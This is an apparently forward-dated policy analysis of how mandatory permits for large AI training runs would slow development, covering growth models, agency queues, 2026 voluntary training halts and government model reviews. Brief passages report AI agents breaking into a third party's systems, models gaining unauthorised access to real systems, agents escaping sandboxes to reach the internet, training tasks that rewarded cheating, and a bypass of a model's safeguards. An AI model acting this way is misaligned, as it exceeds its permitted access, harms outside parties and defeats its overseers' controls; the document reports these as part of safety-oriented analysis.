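Suppose now that nothing overlaps, but that the developer plans its generations independently of each other. Runs planned for January, July and the following January start in April, October and April. The interval is still six months. If C(t) is the computation in the leading run at time t without review, then with review it is

C(t − D).

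This is a lag, meaning that progress follows the same path at the same growth rate, but later. If the computation used in the leading run grows fivefold a year, a three-month lag reduces it at any date to 5^(−0.25), or 0.67, of what it would otherwise have been, a third less. At the slower growth of 3.3-fold a year that Stanford HAI estimated, the reduction is 26%.

The gap in FLOP widens over time. A developer whose leading run starts at 10^26 FLOP would reach 8.4 × 10^27 after three years with the delay, instead of 1.25 × 10^28 without it, a difference of 41 times the size of the original run. But the developer would reach 1.25 × 10^28 only three months later than it would have without the delay.

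Training a model with a third less computation also reduces its capability by less than a third. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A three-month lag therefore amounts to about 3.5 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues, about limits on computing power, that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computation used, so a company that gives up a large share of its computation loses less ground than one might expect. If computation grows fivefold a year, a developer that permanently lost half of its share would be about five months behind.

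### Each generation waits for the last

The delay does more damage if a developer must finish one generation before it can plan the next. It might need the old model to produce training data for the new one, or need to learn which methods failed at full size. The interval then rises from T to T + D. In a period of length t, the developer completes t/(T + D) generations instead of t/T, so its growth rate falls to

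T/(T + D)

of its old value.

If T is six months, D is three months and each generation brings a threefold gain, the developer completes four generations in three years instead of six, for a total gain of 3^4 = 81 instead of 3^6 = 729. Its yearly growth falls from ninefold to about 4.3-fold. If each generation instead brought a gain of about 2.2-fold, which matches fivefold yearly growth without the delay, the three-year total would fall from 125-fold to 25-fold. After three years, the four reviews have put the developer a full year behind, and each later generation adds another three months. If each generation added the same number of points on Epoch AI's index, the yearly increase would fall from 14 points to 9.3.

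The table gives the share of the original growth rate that remains.

| Generation interval | D = 2 weeks | D = 1 month | D = 3 months | D = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 96% | 92% | 80% | 67% |
| 6 months | 93% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 months | 87% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 month | 68% | 50% | 25% | 14% |

It is not obvious which row applies. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with five numbered versions in between, an average of one new version every 56 days. If each version had depended on the last and needed its own permit, a 90-day review would have cut the growth rate to 38% of its original level. But these were probably not all separate generations, since some may have come from further training of an existing model. A large company can also develop several models in parallel, and the more it does this, the closer the effect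 of a review comes to a plain lag, which postpones growth without slowing it.

### Progress that feeds on itself

So far T has been constant. It would shrink if each generation of models helped to build the next one faster. AI companies already use their own models heavily in development. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that by April the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual ways of monitoring them.

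Suppose that the first generation takes six months and every later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Generations completed | Months needed without review | Months needed with D = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 35.2 |
| 7 | 23.7 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 56.8 |

Without review, the intervals shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many generations by month 30. That is impossible, but it describes the runaway acceleration that some people fear. Review keeps the interval from falling below the delay, D, however good the models become at research. A three-month delay allows at most four generations a year, or an 81-fold annual gain if each still brings a threefold improvement.

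In practice, other things would slow the acceleration first. If half of the six months is research that AI can do ten times faster, and the other half is training that it can't speed up, T falls only to 3.3 months. A three-month review would then leave 52% of the growth rate, compared with 67% before the AI help. So a fixed delay reduces the growth rate by a larger share as research gets faster.

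Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build its successors is aimed at this feedback. A wait of 60 to 90 days would let the cycle repeat about four to six times a year. Anthropic's 14-day version would allow 26 repeats, so it is unlikely to slow anyone much.

However, a limit on the number of generations is weaker than a limit on capability. During a review, the developer can still use its existing models to look for better methods, run experiments below the permit threshold and improve the software around its products. If it applies these improvements to the next large run, the gain in each generation may be larger than threefold.

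The evidence that this feedback has started is mixed. According to Epoch AI, growth in its index nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete also sped up, by 40%, that October. But both changes came at around the time of the first reasoning models, so a new training method explains them at least as well as AI-assisted research does. From September 2024 to June 2026, the record scores on the index lie close to a straight line, with no further acceleration. However, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in Pachocki's graph of OpenAI's pretraining losses. One company's losses on its own test data are a narrow measure, but they would show an improvement in pretraining before most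 benchmarks did.

### Whether developers catch up afterwards

According to the "overhang" argument, chips and better methods accumulate while a developer waits, so its next run is larger and makes up for some or all of the delay. The third case assumes instead that nothing useful happens during the wait.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity grows 35% during a three-month wait. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example of a fixed threshold, they add the equivalent of another 32%. Together, the two gains make a run about 1.8 times as effective as it would have been three months earlier.

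A developer could use this advantage to finish sooner. The 116-day run from earlier sections would take about 66 days, so the developer would make up 50 of the 90 days it had lost. Or it could train a bigger model. In the six-month example, nine months of accumulated chips and methods would raise the gain per generation from threefold to 3^1.5, or 5.2-fold. Over three years, four of these generations would multiply to a 729-fold gain, the same as six ordinary ones.

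The truth is presumably in between. Let h be the share of normal progress that continues during a wait and goes into the next run. The remaining growth rate is then

(T + hD)/(T + D)

of the original. With h at zero this is the third case again, and with h at one the growth rate doesn't change. If h is one half, the developer in the example keeps five-sixths of its growth rate, and its three-year gain is 243-fold.

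There are good reasons to expect a high h. A developer's chips, ordered a year earlier, arrive whether or not it has a permit, and researchers can test most ideas in small runs. A law that covered only pretraining would also leave developers free to improve their existing models with reinforcement learning. Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his own proposal for a common limit on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think such a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development, and add that developers could game the measure.

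A fixed delay could still slow growth, because developers can learn some things only by training at full size, and because waiting costs money. If the developer with 25,000 rented chips had no other use for them, a 90-day wait would account for 44% of the combined cost of the wait and the run. Investors may also pay for fewer chips if the returns come later, which would make hardware accumulate more slowly than it does now.

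The most direct testimony comes from Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, postponed a pretraining run in November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he expects the company's smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay, to offset some of the lost time but by no means all of it. His forecast puts h above zero and well below one. He has an interest in making the sacrifice look real, but also in reassuring new shareholders that the delay will do little harm.

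ChinaTalk makes a similar distinction between policies. Limits on what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research, slow the growth of capabilities. Rules that delay the release of finished models don't, because companies keep building in the meantime. A training permit would affect growth much like a release delay if developers can prepare a larger run while they wait, and more like a limit on computing power if they can't.

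Overhang also matters for safety, because a 5.2-fold jump gives the developer and the authority less chance than a threefold jump to notice a new danger at an intermediate size. This is a fair objection to delays that achieve nothing else, but it is weaker if the developer spends the time on security and testing. A permit that states a maximum amount of computation would also stop the developer from enlarging the run.

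### If reviews get longer

D may not stay fixed. More capable models need stronger containment and more tests, so larger runs could take longer to review. Review time would also depend on the authority's staff and caseload. If D starts at three months and rises by a month with each generation, the developer in the sequential example finishes its first four generations in months 9, 19, 30 and 42. After three years it has completed three generations, for a 27-fold gain, and its growth continues to slow.

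Even in the second case, growth is slower, not just postponed, if D keeps rising. The growth rate at any time is the old rate multiplied by one minus the rate at which D increases. If D rises by one month each year, growth is about 8% slower for as long as that continues.

The companies' behaviour suggests that larger runs would wait longer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let smaller-scale work resume after two weeks but held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that later models "will demand more of us". Anthropic set a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and it will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied by January. But when a new run is only moderately larger than the one before, reusing the findings of earlier inspections could save more time than the extra tests add.

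### The halts of 2026

No developer has needed a training permit yet, so nobody has observed the effect of one. The closest comparison is a series of voluntary halts at OpenAI and Anthropic, several of which followed security incidents. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found three in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

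| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments (sets of tasks) it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Longer than two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
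| OpenAI, from late September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The halts in this table covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided when each workload could resume, putting safety and alignment work first. Some small experimental runs were still waiting when the largest run restarted.

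Anthropic's April freeze was narrower still, since it applied to changes rather than to training itself. The company had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. By 31 August it had also resumed most of the reinforcement learning it had paused later in the summer, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

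OpenAI's September halt was broader because it included internal use. Researchers lost their best AI assistants for 11 days, which matters in the feedback case, but a permit requirement for new runs would not have that effect. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI fixed the flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause partly benefited people outside OpenAI.

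OpenAI thinks the halts slowed these companies down. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If computation grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay corresponds to about 17% of the computation in a leading run, or 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index.

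The halts were also a poor model of a permit system. Most came without warning, so the companies couldn't schedule preparation work to overlap with them. A review that a developer knows about a year ahead should delay it less than a sudden stop of the same length. More fundamentally, the halts were separate interruptions, while a permit law would delay every run. A single six-week delay leaves a developer six weeks behind in both the second and the third case, unless it catches up. The two cases give different results only when the delay recurs with each generation, so researchers couldn't tell which case applies even from perfect data on a single halt. They could only use such data to help estimate h.

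### Looking for the halts in the capability index

The expected effect of a two-week pause is far too small to see in Epoch AI's index. The index rises 14 points a year, so a two-week pause would lower it by about half a point. For 3 September 2026, Epoch AI gives a trend value of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record-setting model. The bottom of that interval is 3.3 points below the trend, or 86 days of progress, so even a three-month delay would put the frontier only just outside it.

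The data show what looks like a slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it came out on 9 June, and no later model had beaten it by 1 September, when the data end. The trend line rose by 3.2 points during those 12 weeks. The pauses probably didn't cause this, because the quiet period began more than a month before the Hugging Face incident, and most of the models released in July and August had probably finished their main training before the pauses began. There had also been longer gaps between records when nobody had announced a pause, of 96 days before OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 104 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

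Fable 5 came out about two months after Anthropic's April freeze began and was half a point above the trend, so the same data could be used to argue that halts do no harm. Cleaner training environments may have made it a better model, or it may have come out in May without the freeze. The index can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record what Anthropic had planned.

OpenAI's next release is no more informative. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. But the run OpenAI had held back was for future versions of Astra, so any effect of that delay would show up months later. OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra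 because of its behaviour in tests. An index of released models can't distinguish a model delayed by a training pause from one its developer decided not to release. By late November, thezvi noted in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google had a well-received new model, Gemini Neon. Progress clearly continued, but that doesn't rule out a delay of a few weeks.

There is also no good comparison group. The index follows the best model from any company, so a release by Google can hide a delay at OpenAI. Comparing the companies doesn't help much either, because OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training around the same time and for similar reasons. Both companies were also reacting to unusually rapid progress. If companies pause when their models are improving fastest, pauses will tend to coincide with high growth even if they reduce it.

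Both companies made other changes besides delaying training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. Anthropic had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy earlier in the year. When it delayed pretraining in November, it moved dozens more engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more transfers were under way. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay and the transfers together as an experiment with new speed limits. If Anthropic's next model turns out weaker than the trend, the transfers could be as much a cause as the delay.

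OpenAI's new monitoring may have set OpenAI back more than its two-week pause did. If the 20% overhead applied to all of its training computation, which overstates the effect, OpenAI would have about a sixth less computation for training. With computation growing fivefold a year, that equals a lag of six weeks.

A better test would need each developer's internal records of when, before the halt, it had planned to start its next two or three runs, when it did start them, and how large they were. If Anthropic's January run is six weeks late and the one after it is only two weeks late, the company has made up most of the delay. A permit authority would receive planned start dates with every application, so after a few years it could estimate h for each developer far better than anyone can from public benchmarks.

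## How many applications an agency could handle

An application that needs one month of work can take a year to get a decision if enough others are ahead of it. The delay therefore depends on the agency's staff and caseload as well as on what the law requires it to check.

### Where the waiting time comes from

Suppose an agency has 30 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year on permits, and an application takes 4,000 hours, or about five months for a team of six. (The 4,000 hours are a guess, since nobody has reviewed such an application.) The agency can then decide 12 applications a year. The simplest formula for the average time from filing to decision, in years, is

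W = 1/(capacity − arrivals),

where capacity and arrivals are both numbers per year. The middle column of the table applies this formula, which treats all 30 reviewers as one team that handles one case at a time. The last column uses a longer version of the formula for five teams of six working in parallel.

| Applications a year | One team of 30 | Five teams of six |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 5.3 months |
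| 9 | 4 months | 6.8 months |
| 11 | 12 months | 14.6 months |

In every row of the middle column, the review takes one month on average, and the rest is time in the queue. With 11 applications a year, the average application waits 11 months before anyone opens it. The agency has enough capacity to decide every application it receives, but a queue forms because it can't use idle weeks in a quiet spring to review applications that arrive in a busy autumn. Parallel teams make each review longer, but they stop one difficult case from holding up all the others.

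Questions to the developer also use up capacity. Suppose reviewers send two rounds of questions per application, and each round takes the full team of 30 an extra week and the developer three weeks. The agency's work on each application rises from one month to about one and a half, so it can decide eight applications a year instead of 12. With six applications a year, the average wait at the agency rises from two months to six, and the developer's answers add another month and a half.

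Incomplete files have a similar effect. If half of the applications have something missing, and each of those takes the team an extra half-month, capacity falls to 9.6 applications a year. An agency that receives nine a year would then take an average of 20 months to process each one, instead of four.

Cases may also get harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to a system, and then to many agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation in the results. An agency could compensate by running more tests. If that raised the work per case from 4,000 hours to 5,000, capacity would again fall to 9.6 cases.

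### When only a few firms apply

The simple formula assumes that applications arrive at random from many unconnected applicants over a long period, and that review times vary widely. None of these assumptions fits an industry in which five to ten American companies can afford a frontier run.

Companies buy the same chips and watch each other's releases, so their applications would probably bunch together. If four developers applied in the same week, an agency that needs a month for each would finish the last one after four months, and the average wait would be two and a half months. For four applications a year, the formula gives an average wait of only a month and a half.

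A small number of applicants limits the length of the queue. If there are four developers and each has at most one application pending, nobody waits much longer than four months. A company stuck in the queue doesn't file its next application, so delays reduce the number of applications, and a slow agency can appear to be keeping up.

The longest waits in the table would also take many years to develop. If an agency starts with no backlog, can review 12 applications a year and receives 11, its average wait takes about 46 years to settle at 12 months. The law would probably change several times before then. If every review took exactly one month, the average wait with 11 applications a year would be 6.5 months instead of 12, because variation in review times accounts for half of the time applications spend in the queue.

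The table is therefore a poor forecast for any one year, but it is a good reason to staff an agency well above its expected caseload.

### When applications exceed capacity

If 20 applications arrive each year and the agency can decide 12, the formula gives a negative number, meaning there is no stable average. The backlog grows by eight a year, so after three years 24 applications are waiting, and a developer that files a new one waits two years.

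At that point, the agency's capacity limits developers to starting 12 large runs a year, however good their safeguards are. If developers kept to their original sequence of runs, they would move through it at 12/20, or 60%, of their former speed.

If an agency could issue only a limited number of permits, developers would probably change which training runs they planned. Each would have a strong reason to use its permits for the largest runs it could afford and to cancel smaller ones. A cap on the number of runs therefore only weakly limits total computation, unless each permit also sets a maximum. Companies might also apply early for runs they may never carry out, to hold a place in the queue.

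### Models to review and people to review them

Epoch AI's projections imply about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and an average of nearly 70 a year from 2027 to 2029. Some of these models will come from China or Europe, which would reduce an American agency's caseload. But the projections leave out abandoned and secret runs, and some models need more than one large run. These errors affect the count in opposite directions, so a reasonable starting estimate is 20 applications in the first year and 70 a year soon afterwards. If each permit also required new decisions at two checkpoints, 20 runs would require 60 decisions.

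A lower threshold would lead to far more applications. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028.

The US agency with the most relevant staff is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. The president's budget request for 2027 would raise the total to $27 million. The think tank argues that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has already given it, which doesn't include permits.

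The same analysis assumes about $350,000 a year per employee, with further allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. That makes about $454,000 for each member of staff. If half of the staff reviewed permit applications for 1,600 hours a year each, the budgets would buy the following number of decisions:

| Yearly budget | Staff | Decisions at 4,000 hours each | Decisions at 1,000 hours each |
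|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 33 | 7 | 26 |
| $27 million | 59 | 12 | 48 |
| $84 million | 185 | 37 | 148 |

CAISI at its present size would fall behind in the first year if every case took 4,000 hours. Even the $84 million version could handle only about half of the 70 applications a year expected later. Capacity is higher in the last column, which might apply to repeat runs in a data centre that inspectors already know.

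Finding staff may be harder than finding money. At 4,000 hours per case, each decision in the table costs about $2.3 million, which is less than 2% of the computing cost of a $140 million run. But CAISI has trouble keeping its staff. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre, recently renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent leader. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money, while critics fear it will let politicians alter its findings.

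The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, but counts only $10 million a year for CAISI. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It also seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several discovered by the UK institute and none by CAISI. But the UK institute has no power to approve or refuse anything, so even its larger budget has never had to pay for formal decisions that a company might challenge in court.

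The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025. Many of them work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. The Office's money comes from the European Commission's wider budget, so its spending is hard to compare with that of the other two. If the EU turned its 10^25 FLOP notification requirement into a permit requirement, even the low end of the 2028 estimate would amount to nearly one model for each 2025 staff member, although those models would have arrived over several years.

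A government could move much of this work to private evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, and report to the Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The Department would then handle only the rare alarming case. This would shorten the government's queue, but the evaluators would need the same scarce experts, so developers could still have to wait for a private firm.

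### Government reviews of AI models so far

Governments have reviewed finished models and restricted access to them, but have not yet ruled on applications to train. Little has been published about how long even the reviews of finished models take. NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, says the centre's agreements with developers allow it to evaluate models before and after release, but doesn't say how long an evaluation typically takes. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of three of the agreements from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The centre's NIST page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but its developer, Z.ai, had already released the weights in June, so no developer was waiting for the result.

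Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set a window of up to 30 days for voluntary access. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The length of the window mainly affects how many models are under test at once. In any steady process, the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case takes. With 70 models a year, an agency would be testing about three models at once with a 14-day window, six with a 30-day window, and 17 with a 90-day window. An agency with a fixed staff could therefore give each model roughly the same total attention under any of these windows, but a longer window would spread it over more weeks. A longer window helps mainly with work that can't be hurried, such as training a better safeguard and testing it again.

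The White House order also lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the capability threshold is classified, so developers may need to ask, and answering them takes staff time. Officials said in early August that they had finished the detailed framework on schedule, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. A permit agency that kept its requirements secret would presumably receive many incomplete applications.

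Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

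The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

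It's not clear how much of that time was needed to solve the technical problem. Anthropic claims that much weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Transformer's account also suggests that testing was not the main cause of the delay. It describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have counted for little.

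In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). From 26 June, only customers the government had cleared could use the model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran more tests. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after the discussions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

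A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, but a company that had just watched its main competitor lose two models might not have felt free to refuse. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

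Together the two cases took 27 days, from 12 June to 9 July. At that rate, the government would handle about 27 models a year. But senior officials took part in both decisions, and they could hardly do this every fortnight.

Several governments may also want to look at the same model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. When two agencies each need 30 days, a developer waits 30 days if it can submit to both at once and 60 if it must submit to one after the other.

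**China's registration system.** China has by far the largest caseload. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and about 750 by the end of 2025. There is no official average processing time, but Chinese lawyers commonly tell applicants to expect three to six months. If each registration took four months, a rate of about 450 a year would mean that about 150 applications that eventually succeed were open at any time.

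China can handle so many partly because provincial offices examine the files first and much of the test is standardised. Under the national standard, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Officials can check numbers like these quickly. But the test mainly covers political and other unlawful content, and a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

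| Case | What the government examined or restricted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Access to released models | 18 days (14 for some US users of Mythos 5) |
| GPT-5.6 | Wider release after a restricted one | 13 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access before release to partners | Up to 30 days |
| China's registration | Services offered to the public | Commonly three to six months |

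None of these times is a good estimate for a training permit. The American officials had a working model to test, and Anthropic could satisfy them by adding a classifier. A developer that fails a security inspection before training may need to rebuild part of a data centre. A delay before training can also cost more, because the cluster may stand idle.

The lessons about staff and procedure do apply to AI permits. The American cases moved fast because there were only two of them and important people wanted them settled. China's system handles hundreds of applications because officials have turned much of the review into a checklist, and a permit agency could do the same for physical security or the isolation of a cluster. A checklist for judging whether a new training method is dangerous would be much harder to write.

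### Reactors and chip exports

Licensing nuclear reactors resembles issuing permits for training runs in that there are few applicants, the projects are expensive and the regulator decides before the project goes ahead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from receiving the application in March 2008 to issuing the licences in February 2012. It issued a construction permit for the Hermes test reactor in Tennessee in December 2023, about two years after accepting the application in November 2021.

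In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up the Commission's work, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The clearest result so far is the review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. The Commission had planned for the review to take 27 months, but finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application.

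The reforms don't fully explain the faster reviews. Vogtle's licences covered both construction and operation, while Hermes and TerraPower applied only for permission to build and would need another licence to operate. The Hermes review was fast even though it ended before either reform, which suggests that the narrower question explains part of the difference. A training permit that mostly certifies security and containment might also be quick to review because its scope is narrow. But the Commission has nearly 3,000 staff and decades of experience with nuclear technology, which an agency reviewing training runs might lack.

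Export licensing works on a different scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security received 37,943 applications for export licences of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 and took 38 days on average to process each one, so about 4,000 were open at any time. Most were routine, but licences for AI chips depend much more on policy. After the government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company could not resume sales to China that spring, no matter how complete its paperwork was. In mid-July it said that officials had promised to grant licences, and the first ones came about four weeks later. Licences for chips bound for the United Arab Emirates came about five months after the US and Emirati governments announced an agreement in May 2025.

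The caseload could grow suddenly too. By March 2026, Commerce officials had drafted a rule requiring permission for virtually all AI chip exports, though they might still change or abandon it, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). A permit agency would face the same problem if the legislature lowered the compute threshold without adding staff.

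For training permits, the H20 case is probably more instructive than the 38-day average. An agency can have enough staff for every application and still leave an important one undecided because its political superiors haven't made up their minds. The queue formula doesn't account for this kind of delay.

### Slow review as a defect or as a brake

Opponents of licensing argue that slow review delays AI development and brings little benefit. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, praises the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 because companies can choose their own auditors, which it argues avoids "the common pitfalls of government-run licensing". It also accepts that checking a company's procedures in advance can reveal flaws before they do harm, so it mostly objects to the government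 acting as gatekeeper.

People who think AI is advancing too fast may want a slow agency. The bill by Sanders and Casar would slow development explicitly, by pausing advanced work. Some developers also accept delays for safety in their own internal reviews. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It says the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but that the extra confidence is worth it.

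People use OpenAI's delay to test a model or repair its safeguards, though, whereas time in a government queue is mostly wasted. In the first example, the agency works on an application for one of the 12 months it takes to clear, and the developer could spend the other 11 gathering chips for a larger run. The wait also depends on how many applications the agency receives, not on how dangerous the run is. The same run takes two months to clear with six applications a year and 12 months with 11, so a careful developer could wait a year merely because its competitors filed many applications.

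Any delay gives the rest of society time to prepare, as supporters of slowing AI development could point out, even if no one is reviewing the applications. That matters if the danger comes mainly from speed, but a queue is an unreliable way to get the delay. Congress could eliminate the queue by doubling the agency's budget, and an agency under pressure could do so by approving applications without reading them properly. A backlog also gives well-connected companies a reason to ask officials to move them to the front, and after the events of June 2026 they would know which officials to ask.

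A legislature that wants slower AI development can write the delay into law, either as a minimum waiting period, like the one Amodei proposes before a new model helps build its successors, or as a yearly limit on the number or size of training runs. It could then give the agency enough staff to finish its reviews within that time. Everyone would know how long the wait was and who had chosen it, and voters who disagreed could try to change it. Supporters of a slowdown might reasonably worry that such a visible delay would never pass, and that underfunding the agency is the only way to get one.

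## Deadlines for review and approval by default

A legislature can limit the wait for a permit by setting a statutory review deadline, a legal time limit for the decision. Americans often call this a "shot clock", after the basketball rule. How much the deadline helps applicants depends on what happens when the authority misses it.

The weakest deadline is a target with no sanction, so if the authority misses it, the applicant keeps waiting. A right to sue is stronger, because a court can order the authority to decide, though usually not to approve. Under deemed approval, the applicant may start once the deadline passes without a decision. Under deemed refusal, a missed deadline counts as a rejection, which at least ends the uncertainty, and a company can often appeal against a refusal when it couldn't appeal while the application was pending. The 90-day limit in S. 5616 worked roughly like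 deemed approval, since a developer could release its model unless officials prohibited it.

### When the clock runs

Most review periods start only when the application is complete, and the authority usually decides whether it is. A 60-day limit therefore rarely ends 60 days after the application arrives. For new chemicals in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first screens each notice for missing information, and the legal 90-day review period begins only after the notice passes, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors.

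Regulators seem to reject fairly few applications outright as incomplete when applicants know what to send. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that the agency turned away 4% of 2,475 drug applications at this stage. A new permit authority would probably turn away more, at least in its first years, because nobody would yet have seen a good application.

People can also dispute what a file must contain. In February 2025 the US antitrust agencies began to require a longer form for mergers, to help them spot problems within the first waiting period. A court struck the form down a year later. A longer form takes longer to fill in, but it leaves officials with fewer questions to ask afterwards.

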